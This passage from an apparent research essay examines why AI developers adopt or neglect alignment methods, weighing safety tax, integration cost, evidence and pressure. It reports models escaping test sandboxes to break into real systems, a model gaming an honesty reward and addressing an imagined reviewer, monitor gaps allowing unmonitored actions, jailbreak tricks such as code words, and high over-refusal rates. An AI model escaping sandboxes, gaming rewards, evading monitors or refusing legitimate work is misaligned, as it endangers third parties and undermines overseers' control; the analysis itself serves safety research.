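Training took about 10 minutes for DirectRefusal and 15 for SafeChain on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Both methods are very easy to add, but no developer would want to release a model that had lost half its reasoning accuracy. This is good evidence that low integration cost is not enough for a technique to be adopted.

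The study by Huang and colleagues is weaker evidence about the tax that developers face in practice. It used only supervised fine-tuning, and they point out that their results may not apply to reinforcement learning. They also trained on safety data alone, whereas a developer can mix in reasoning tasks. The tax also varied between models. With SafeChain, a reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only one percentage point on the science benchmark GPQA, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points and became no safer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, argues that because of results like these, researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that safety always makes a model less useful. Canale similarly defines the tax at a fixed level of safety, so that a method doesn't appear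 to have a low tax just because it does very little.

Researchers have since proposed several ways to reduce the tax. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), some build better safety datasets, and one method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have effectively eliminated the tax. Their method uses reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step, the software calculates one change to the weights that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, so that their inner product is negative, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning:

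g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

For small steps, the corrected change, g̃_s, should not make reasoning worse.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, the average score across five capability benchmarks fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. The capability average includes a six-point drop on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Five other safety or reinforcement-learning methods left the capability average between 60.0 and 63.5. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the capability average rose slightly. The largest model tested was DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and its score on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell from 86.6 to 85.3. These models also received extra training in mathematics and code, so comparing them with the original models may understate the capability loss. A stricter test would compare each model with a copy that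 received the same extra training without the safety training.

The loss is larger when measured by refusals. Sun and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The original model refused 4.7% of them. After safety training with two earlier methods, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, models refused 35% and 64.7%. With SAVeR², the rate was 22.3% if training included additional harmless requests and 47.7% if it didn't. The safety scores in the main comparison match the version without them, so the model with almost no capability loss seems to have refused nearly half of the test requests. These requests were chosen to be difficult, and the rate in ordinary use would be much lower. But customers whose legitimate work sounds dangerous, such as security researchers, would often get such refusals.

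SAVeR² also requires far more engineering than 1,000 refusal examples. It needs a warm-up stage, training data of a difficulty each model can handle, four safety rewards graded by another language model, and separate gradients for safety and reasoning. The 671-billion-parameter run took 500 steps on 1,024 Huawei chips. Without the gradient correction, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. A developer could reasonably decide that this gain is worth the extra code, but it would be accepting a higher integration cost to reduce the performance tax. A method with a low tax in a published comparison may therefore be harder to integrate.

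### What would refute the view

If capability loss and running cost decide adoption, developers should quickly adopt methods that have almost no performance tax. RLHF fits because companies adopted it despite the work involved. The policy against prompt injection that Reflection gave Beam also fits, since it caused no loss on capability tests, but it was only a few sentences long, so low integration cost explains its adoption just as easily. SAVeR² is too new to be evidence either way.

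It is harder to tell why a method goes unused. Huang and colleagues list five alternative safety methods, including Circuit Breakers, that industry had not widely adopted by March 2025. They don't report how much each would reduce performance or why companies passed it over, so we can't tell from the list whether the tax was responsible. The view also risks becoming impossible to refute, because whenever developers ignore a method that appears to have no tax, a defender can say that it must have a hidden one on some other task the model has to do.

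A fair test would therefore set the standard in advance. For example, a method might qualify if, on a production-scale model, it causes no measurable loss on the developer's own capability tests, adds less than 1% to inference compute, and doesn't increase refusals of harmless requests. There should also be good evidence that it works and some pressure on developers to adopt it. Otherwise, weak evidence or a lack of interest could explain why nobody uses it. If several developers knew about such a method and left it unused for a year or two, the view that capability loss and running cost decide adoption would be wrong about that method. The evidence against the view would be stronger if developers gave the engineering work as their reason, or adopted the method soon after someone made it easier to integrate without changing its performance.

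The view would also be wrong if developers routinely ran safety measures that made their products noticeably slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse, because that would show that pressure to adopt such measures can outweigh market incentives. Runtime classifiers are a useful case to check because their compute cost has fallen but they still require engineering work.

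## The case that weak evidence and weak pressure decide

Developers may not use a method that is cheap to run and fairly easy to integrate, because they doubt that it works or because nobody requires them to use it. Buck's model of pressure and inconvenience assumes the method is reliable, but a developer with little evidence that a method works has no reason to weigh pressure against inconvenience. If the method does work but developers are under almost no pressure to use it, even a slight inconvenience will keep them from adopting it, and it would be misleading to blame the inconvenience.

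Weak evidence also makes integration more expensive. Suppose a developer can find out whether a method works in production only by integrating it. If each attempt costs I, and a share q of the methods that did well in papers also work in production, the average cost of getting one working method is

I/q.

If, for illustration, I is 20 engineer-weeks and q is 0.2, that comes to 100 engineer-weeks. Better testing before integration might raise q to 0.8 and reduce that to 25, without making any method easier to integrate.

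### Methods that do not work well enough

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a well-documented example. An SAE is an extra network that represents a language model's activations as a combination of a few features, called latents, from a very large set. Researchers hoped that each latent would match a concept people could understand, which might help them tell, for example, whether a model was only pretending to be aligned. Google DeepMind's interpretability team invested heavily in the idea. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

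They compared SAEs with a linear probe on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A linear probe is a simple activation probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless requests that looked harmful. They expected SAEs to do better on these unfamiliar prompts, because a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

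The linear probe's AUROC (the probability that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one) was 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A detector that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

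SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team removed such differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods identified flaws in datasets about as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

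Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority but still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations. Integration cost had little to do with the decision. An SAE detector and a linear probe both need access to the model's activations, so much of the engineering is the same, and Google DeepMind later put probes into production even though this meant a complex change. An SAE is more expensive because it has to be trained first, but it would have been the worse detector even if it were free.

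Training methods can also work poorly after a developer has integrated them. In February 2026 Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, with a reward meant to encourage honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model kept gaming this reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It had also started writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model. The honesty reward was already part of the pipeline, but it didn't reliably make the model honest. A shorter experiment on a smaller model could easily have ended before anyone noticed the problem.

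Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its own research. In one experiment, Claude devised methods for correcting alignment failures, with encouraging results. But Anthropic notes that the failures were narrower than those in production, and that the researchers didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Methods with this much evidence are worth testing further, but a production team could reasonably decline to add them to its next model.

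Even the company that trains a model may not know which of its methods are working. Anthropic built a simulation of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during an evaluation. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that updated training environments contributed to the improvement. In a separate test, additional alignment environments reduced biased reasoning, one of the behaviours behind the incident. But Anthropic could not trace that behaviour to a single root cause, and it was unsure how well the simulation's results apply to the real world. A competitor deciding whether to copy Anthropic's training would have even less evidence.

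### How two companies responded to the incidents of 2026

If methods go unused mainly because nobody requires them, developers should adopt them quickly when pressure rises, even if the engineering is no easier. Events in the summer of 2026 are a rough test of this. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The models reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traced the attack to its models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

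Anthropic began reviewing its evaluations on 23 July, according to a letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline but were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration. It reported three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

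OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitoring, which could have helped. In this method, one model reads another's reasoning and actions and flags signs of misbehaviour. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents went unmonitored in March, mainly in bespoke or local setups. OpenAI also monitored many of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. But it acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not monitor the evaluations that led to the attack.

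Coverage then grew quickly. OpenAI announced a much broader requirement in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, 29 days after it traced the attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describe later stages.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI monitored or required staff to monitor |
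|---|---|
| Before the July attack | Most internal coding agents and many frontier reinforcement-learning runs |
| 18 August | All reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all tool use by the stronger Astra models |
| Late October | All frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, and internal coding agents |
| 18 November | All internal deployments that use tools |

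Anthropic made its largest transfer of staff in early April, before the July incidents, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The pressure came from inside the company, where the security team had concluded that the risks were growing faster than the defences, partly because well-resourced attackers might want to steal Mythos and partly because so many AI agents now worked on Anthropic's systems. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

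Also in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Its staff had been creating environments faster than they could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the models' chain of thought. During the freeze, the company rebuilt the software and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It put each flagged environment back only after fixing it.

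None of this covered evaluations properly, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. After the July incidents, it built a classifier that detects an attempt to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It then built a similar classifier for higher-risk RL environments, which it had paused for several weeks. Both were in use by 31 August, 39 days after the review began.

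### Priority as well as difficulty

This speed is good evidence that engineering was only part of the earlier obstacle. If Anthropic could build and deploy a real-time classifier within six weeks of starting its review, difficulty alone cannot explain why it didn't have one in June. It had put a great deal of effort into security that spring, but on other work. OpenAI's monitors already covered coding agents, and extending them to evaluations took about a month once the company decided to do it.

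The companies had also deliberately left some existing safeguards out of these evaluations because they trusted the sandboxes. Developers often remove safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the standing instructions and surrounding software from its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents.

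OpenAI's staff had also seen warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that models had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes a second alert on 27 June, which also didn't stop the evaluation. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the message board. Better monitoring is of limited use if the people who receive alerts don't pass them on or have no authority to stop the work. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on passing on alerts and stopping work, which need little new software but require managers to accept that an alert may delay a training run.

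Defenders of the view that inconvenience matters most can reply that a response to a crisis shows that a company can do the work, but not that the work is easy. In this case it took a lot of effort. If Anthropic's 150 engineers spent ten weeks on their new work, that would come to 1,500 engineer-weeks, before counting the features that product teams didn't build. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It described the security work as having "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the model activity being monitored, and that compute is needed for as long as the monitoring runs. No company could respond like this to every promising method.

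A crisis can also make the engineering temporarily easier. Anthropic's freeze spared its engineers from working around other people's changes for a month, and OpenAI's pause gave engineers time to secure systems that would normally have been in use. In Buck's terms, the pressure rose while the inconvenience fell, so the same engineers would have taken longer to do this work in an ordinary month.

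The companies also had a head start. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that many of the alignment methods in its response were in development well before the attack, and that the company was now applying them more broadly. The 29 days therefore exclude the time it took to build the original system. Most of what Anthropic did also built on existing monitoring and environment reviews. We can infer little from this history about how long a company would take to adopt a published method that none of its engineers had tried.

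The incidents also provided better evidence for monitoring. Before July, someone who wanted to monitor every evaluation had to argue that a model might escape a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated. The incidents showed that this could happen and gave the company a record of a real attack on which to test its monitors. When OpenAI replayed that record with the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This result probably overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI had used lessons from the attack to improve its detection of the same behaviours. A new escape in September was a fairer test, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes.

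Pressure can get a method into use before there is good evidence of how reliable it is. Anthropic's new offline monitors, which look for signs of sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that concerned the company most. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, Redwood Research and METR, an AI safety evaluator, found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

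Pressure and evidence changed together in the summer, so that period cannot show which mattered more. April's events separate them slightly better. Anthropic moved its engineers then without any public incident, because its own staff had judged the risk to be serious. This suggests that a company's leaders can overcome a lot of inconvenience if they are convinced of the need. However, all of this evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, and they have an obvious interest in appearing responsive.

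### Law and company policy

A company cannot rely on incidents as the signal to adopt a safeguard. Laws and published policies can maintain some pressure between crises, and one such policy affected OpenAI's decisions in August. The company's Preparedness Framework said that if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, OpenAI would pause development to work out further safeguards. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), although it agreed that the attack had made the work more urgent. The pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety concerns. It's hard to know whether the company would have followed its policy so strictly without the attack a few weeks earlier.

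Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies heavily on public plans and reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and notes that many of them will need large efforts across the company. Anthropic also publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. The August edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). Staff can cite published goals when they ask for engineers, and outsiders can use them to notice delays. But a company can also relax its own rules, as Anthropic did when version 3 dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

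Law is harder for a company to change, but it may not apply where the problem occurs. An internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and The Next Web noted that Europe's reporting rules might not cover such a model. The European Union's AI Act mainly covers systems that companies put on the market or into service, whereas the incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Members of Congress can send letters asking questions, as Rep. Casar did. A company that expects such letters has a reason to keep better records, but a letter does not oblige it to use any particular safeguard.

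Published policies have a similar limit. OpenAI's framework requires enough protection at a given level of risk but lets the company decide how to provide it. A developer under that kind of pressure will probably start with the tools it already has, as both companies did in 2026. Pressure may therefore determine how much safety work a company does, while integration cost still affects which methods it chooses.

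## How to tell which cost caused a stall

We can't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of evidence in the events of summer 2026, and we have the same problem with most stalled methods. We need to know where the three explanations make different predictions, what it means for a cost to cause a stall, and which evidence could show that it did.

### Four points in dispute

The most basic disagreement is about whether integration cost is large compared with the performance tax. People who blame inconvenience for stalls think it often is, at least for methods that barely affect the model, while people who blame capability loss and running cost think it rarely is. Those who blame weak evidence and weak pressure can accept either answer, because they think developers rarely get as far as comparing the two.

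The possible explanations also make different predictions about whether easy methods spread faster. Suppose two methods work equally well and have the same performance tax, but one takes a week to install and the other takes six months. If inconvenience matters, developers should adopt the easier one sooner. Otherwise, ease should make little difference, and adoption should depend on the tax, the evidence or the pressure. Ease alone is clearly not enough, since DirectRefusal was easy to apply but damaged a model's reasoning.

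Integration costs may also continue after adoption. If they don't, we would expect a method that reaches production to stay there until something better replaces it. If maintenance takes a lot of work, we would expect developers to sometimes drop a working method when they move to a new model, and experienced teams to turn down methods they expect to be hard to maintain.

Finally, the engineering work may be getting easier. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If writing code was the main obstacle, neglected methods should start to appear in production models fairly soon. If they don't, something else was holding them back, possibly another part of integration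 cost, such as evaluation.

### The adoption inequality

Buck's model compares pressure with inconvenience as a whole. To find out which cost matters, we have to separate them. Over a fixed period, such as a year, a developer has reason to adopt a method if

G + P > R + F + E + M + D.

On the left, G is what the company gains from the method, and P is what it is worth to the company to satisfy the pressure it faces. On the right, R is the running cost, including any lost capability priced as extra compute. F is the cost of building the method into the pipeline, E the cost of evaluating it, M the cost of maintaining it, and D the cost of any delay. R is therefore the performance tax in money, and the other four terms make up integration cost. (The earlier version, P + G > I, treated the performance tax as a reduction in G.)

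Weak evidence lowers the expected gain from a method. If the method would yield a gain of G when it works, and the developer thinks it has a probability q of working in production, the expected gain is qG. A method that would be worth 40 if it worked is worth only 8 when q is 0.2, so a total cost of 10 would block it unless pressure made up the difference.

The inequality gives "cause" a definite meaning, even though no company could fill in all these numbers accurately. A cost caused a stall if the developer would have adopted the method with that cost at zero and everything else unchanged. In each of the four cases below, benefit and pressure add up to 10, and the developer rejects the method.

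| Case | Running cost | Integration cost | Adopts with no running cost? | Adopts with no integration cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost blocks the method | 12 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Integration cost blocks it | 3 | 12 | No | Yes |
| Each cost is enough to block it | 12 | 12 | No | No |
| Only the two together block it | 6 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

If each cost is enough to block the method, removing only one changes nothing, because the other still exceeds 10. Both costs matter, and the developer will adopt the method once both have fallen, but whichever falls last will seem to have been the obstacle. Suppose researchers cut the running cost to 3 one year and developers still don't adopt the method. The next year, a new software library cuts the integration cost to 3, and they adopt it. An observer would probably blame the integration cost for the whole stall, but would have blamed the running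 cost if the library had come first.

If neither cost would block adoption alone but the two together do, removing either one would end the stall, so each counts as a cause. In that case, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the stall integration cost caused.

Pressure needs a different test, because setting it to zero would never persuade a company to adopt a method. A fair test is to raise pressure to a level that companies have actually faced, such as the pressure on OpenAI after its models attacked Hugging Face, and ask whether the company would then have adopted the method. Without that limit, "there was too little pressure" would be true of every stall and explain very little about any of them, because enough pressure would make a company adopt almost anything.

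### An example in dollars

In this illustrative example, some of the figures come from a real company. A developer spends $10 billion a year on inference, and a safety method adds 1%, or $100 million a year. Ten engineers need six months to build the method into the company's systems. If each costs $1 million a year, their work costs $5 million, a twentieth of one year's overhead.

A $10 billion bill is high but plausible for a leading company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, or about $4.8 billion a year. A 1% overhead on that would be $48 million, still more than nine times the engineers' pay. The $1 million per engineer is a guess, but the overhead would still be larger if the figure were much higher. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6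 million over 12 months, according to Mint. Even if each engineer would otherwise have brought in that much, five engineer-years would cost $33 million.

The overhead could also cost more than the computing bill. Anthropic states in its filing that customers want more computing power than it has, so using some for a safety method may reduce sales. In the first half of 2026, its sales were about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving models. At that ratio, $100 million of overhead could displace up to $680 million of sales, unless the company took the computing power from research instead.

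These numbers suggest that running cost matters most, but they depend on the size of the developer. Most of the development cost of alignment doesn't depend on model size, although Leike adds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that companies probably put more effort into larger models, because a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team. If the engineering still costs $5 million, it equals a 1% overhead on an inference bill of $500 million. A start-up with a bill of $100 million would pay $1 million for the overhead and $5 million for the engineers. Wages could therefore determine whether a small developer adopts a method, or whether any developer adopts one with almost no overhead and little benefit to the company.

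Delay can be much more expensive than either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $81 billion, or about $1.6 billion a week. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week.

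| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1% overhead for a year | 1% of $10 billion | $100 million |
| Ten engineers for six months | 5 engineer-years at $1 million | $5 million |
| One week's delay, upper bound | $81 billion ÷ 52 | $1.6 billion |

The figure for delay is an upper bound on the sales lost in that week, because most customers would keep paying for the existing model while they waited for the new one. A week's delay would still cost more than the engineers if it lost the company 0.3% of that week's revenue, and more than a year's overhead if it lost 6.4%. If some customers left for a competitor and stayed there, the company would also lose sales in later weeks.

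Suppose that benefit and pressure together are worth $50 million to this developer. It would reject the method with a 1% overhead even if the engineers worked for free. It would accept a method with no overhead if the engineers' pay were the only cost, but not if the work also caused a week's delay that lost more than about 3% of that week's revenue. Wages don't decide either case, so if integration cost stops affordable methods at large companies, it must usually do so through delay, a shortage of specialists or risk to a training run.

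Not every method causes a delay. Engineers can often add a monitor that runs outside the model after release, but a training method has to be ready before the relevant stage begins. Companies also accept delays they think are justified. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it had put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

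A shortage of specialists would not show up in the wage bill. The blogger thezvi puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so ten engineers are 0.2% of its staff. But far fewer people can safely change a production training run. If there are 40, ten are a quarter of the total. The real cost of assigning them to a safety method is the value of the other work they would have done. If they could otherwise have made inference 1% cheaper, that cost is $100 million a year.

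The expected loss from disrupting a training run can also exceed the engineers' pay. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $33 million a day. In February, the company discarded three days of training from its Claude Mythos Preview run. If that run used a third of the daily spending, which is only a guess, the lost compute cost about $33 million. A one-in-five chance of such a loss has an expected cost of more than $6 million. A pipeline team that turns down a training method that takes little work to add may be much more concerned about this risk than about the hours of work.

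### Which evidence counts most

The best test would be a method that became easier to integrate while its performance, the evidence for it and the pressure to use it stayed the same. If developers then adopted it, integration cost was a cause of the stall. If they didn't, another cost may have been enough to block adoption.

Fairness toolkits show how hard it is to find such a case. These software libraries, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, help developers check whether a model treats groups of people differently. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this and similar work at companies. In studies from before 2022, few participants were familiar with the toolkits. Studies since 2023 have found practitioners using the toolkits in their daily work and praising them for removing the need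 to build everything from scratch.

The toolkits already existed when hardly anyone used them. By the time adoption rose, companies had written internal policies, created specialist jobs and started to prepare for new regulation. This order suggests that easier tools made little difference until the pressure rose, though they may well have mattered after that. The studies also had different participants, which could explain part of the change.

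The next best evidence comes from matched pairs of methods that have similar performance taxes and similar evidence behind them but different integration costs. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes would make a poor pair because the probes also worked better. The researchers' reputation can distort the comparison too. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety benchmarks for language models, surveyed 42 researchers. They broadly agreed that a benchmark's authors, institution and location are associated with its adoption, and most expected at least runnable code with a minimal example. If a famous laboratory also publishes better code, it is hard to tell whether its reputation or its code helped its method spread.

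Published scores may also be too unreliable to show which methods perform equally well. Redwood Research warned in its 2021 question session that papers often claim to improve on an older technique that works just as well when used properly. Researchers have little incentive to check. A developer that chooses the old method over the new one may therefore be losing nothing.

Adopters' accounts are weaker evidence about causes, but they are the best source on what the work involved and how long it took. Their emphasis depends on the audience. A safety team has a reason to tell other researchers how much effort its work required, while a company selling shares has a reason to sound like an ordinary business. thezvi argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety in its prospectus. A reader might therefore underestimate P from the prospectus alone, or overestimate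 it from the company's safety posts alone.

Interviews come last because they record what people believe about a decision, and those beliefs may be mistaken or convenient. If two costs are each enough to block a method, an infrastructure engineer will probably remember the engineering problems and a product manager the slower responses, and both will be right. But interviews can cover methods that a company considered and rejected, which adopters' accounts leave out almost by definition.

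Unreported failures affect all four kinds of evidence. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It notes that companies may have good reasons to keep some research private, such as to avoid helping people evade their defences. A failed integration attempt is even less likely to appear in a paper, because it brings little credit and may reveal how the company's systems work.

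Suppose a developer tries 20 methods, puts ten into production and abandons ten because they are too hard to integrate. If it publicly describes eight of the successes and one of the failures, outsiders will see eight successes in nine attempts and conclude that integration is rarely a serious obstacle. Underreporting can also make outsiders overestimate the obstacle. If the developer abandons a method because it doesn't work, without saying so, outsiders will see a promising paper and an unused method, and may wrongly conclude that the method was too hard to integrate.

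### Surveys and interviews with developers

No published survey or interview study seems to have asked staff at the leading AI companies why they leave alignment methods unused. Some studies cover related questions. GovAI's *New Survey* measured how much experts agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do, but did not examine why the companies don't do it. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) is about people who build software on top of AI models and usually have no say in how the models are trained.

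*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks in universities and industry. The interviews showed a gap between the intended purpose of benchmarks and their usefulness for evaluating deployed systems, partly because raters often disagree about what counts as safe and partly because nobody is sure how to make results carry over to real use. This gives some support to the view that developers lack convincing evidence, although five interviews are very few and benchmarks are not alignment methods.

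The review by Deng and colleagues is the closest substitute. More than 120 of its 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development, which fits weak pressure. More than 100 mention that the available tools and guidelines are too abstract to apply to real development pipelines, which fits integration cost. At least 60 studies mention both, so we can't tell from the totals which matters more. The totals also count studies that mention a problem, not decisions that the problem changed. Of the studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

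Practitioners in these studies suggested four ways to win more support from their managers: reduce the effort required, point to long-term profit and reputation, show that customers want the work, and cite regulation. Reducing effort lowers the costs on the right side of the inequality, while the other three raise the benefit or the pressure. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies finding time and money for the work, as one would expect if much of the cost doesn't depend on company size. But most of this research concerns fairness, transparency and privacy at a wide range of companies, and its findings may not apply to training frontier models.

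A more useful study would ask staff at several leading companies to list every alignment method they had seriously considered in the past two years, including those they had abandoned. For each method, staff would estimate the engineering work and running cost, then say whether halving either one, or having stronger evidence, would have changed the decision. Companies could make the answers more reliable by recording them when they made each decision, before anyone knew how the method had turned out elsewhere. Companies would probably take part only if the researchers kept their names and technical details confidential.

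## Runtime monitors: trading compute for engineering work

Runtime monitors are the best-documented case of alignment research becoming part of a product. They check what passes between a model and its users, and can stop a dangerous answer before the user receives it. Anthropic has described two generations of monitors for Claude, and Google DeepMind has described its monitors for Gemini. Both companies give figures for running cost and some detail about the engineering, so we can estimate how integration cost compares with the performance tax.

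### The first generation and its price

Anthropic's monitors defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first generation. The team began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. The list allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers on each topic, and the team expanded this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known jailbreaks. It then fine-tuned two language models on the results. One checks the user's prompt. The other scores the answer after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through without making other users wait for a complete check.

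The prototype was far too cautious to release. Its classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, the team switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, listed many more harmless topics and reset the thresholds. In automated tests, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer queries and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

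Sharma and colleagues calculated the overhead by applying estimated per-token costs to a sample of Claude.ai queries, assuming an efficient implementation. The 0.38% refusal figure represents only 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations, and neither figure was measured in a live product.

Four months later, in May 2025, Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind on Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, at first only to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports far fewer false alarms than in the research version, so the 0.38% probably didn't apply to the deployed one. It describes the compute overhead only as "moderate", the same word Sharma and colleagues had used for 23.7%.

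Anthropic was under pressure from its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 was such a model. If the overhead was close to 23.7%, Anthropic accepted a much larger performance tax than the 10% that Jan Leike thought might be prohibitive.

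Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the overhead and refusals of the 2025 system had limited its "deployment viability", whereas Sharma and colleagues had presented it as viable. Both could be right if a company will accept that much overhead and that many refusals to protect one model against one kind of weapon, but not to protect every model against everything it worries about.

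### Exchange classifiers, cascades and probes

Attackers had also exploited the fact that neither classifier in the first design saw the whole conversation. Some scattered a harmful request across a harmless-looking codebase and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in code words, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt.

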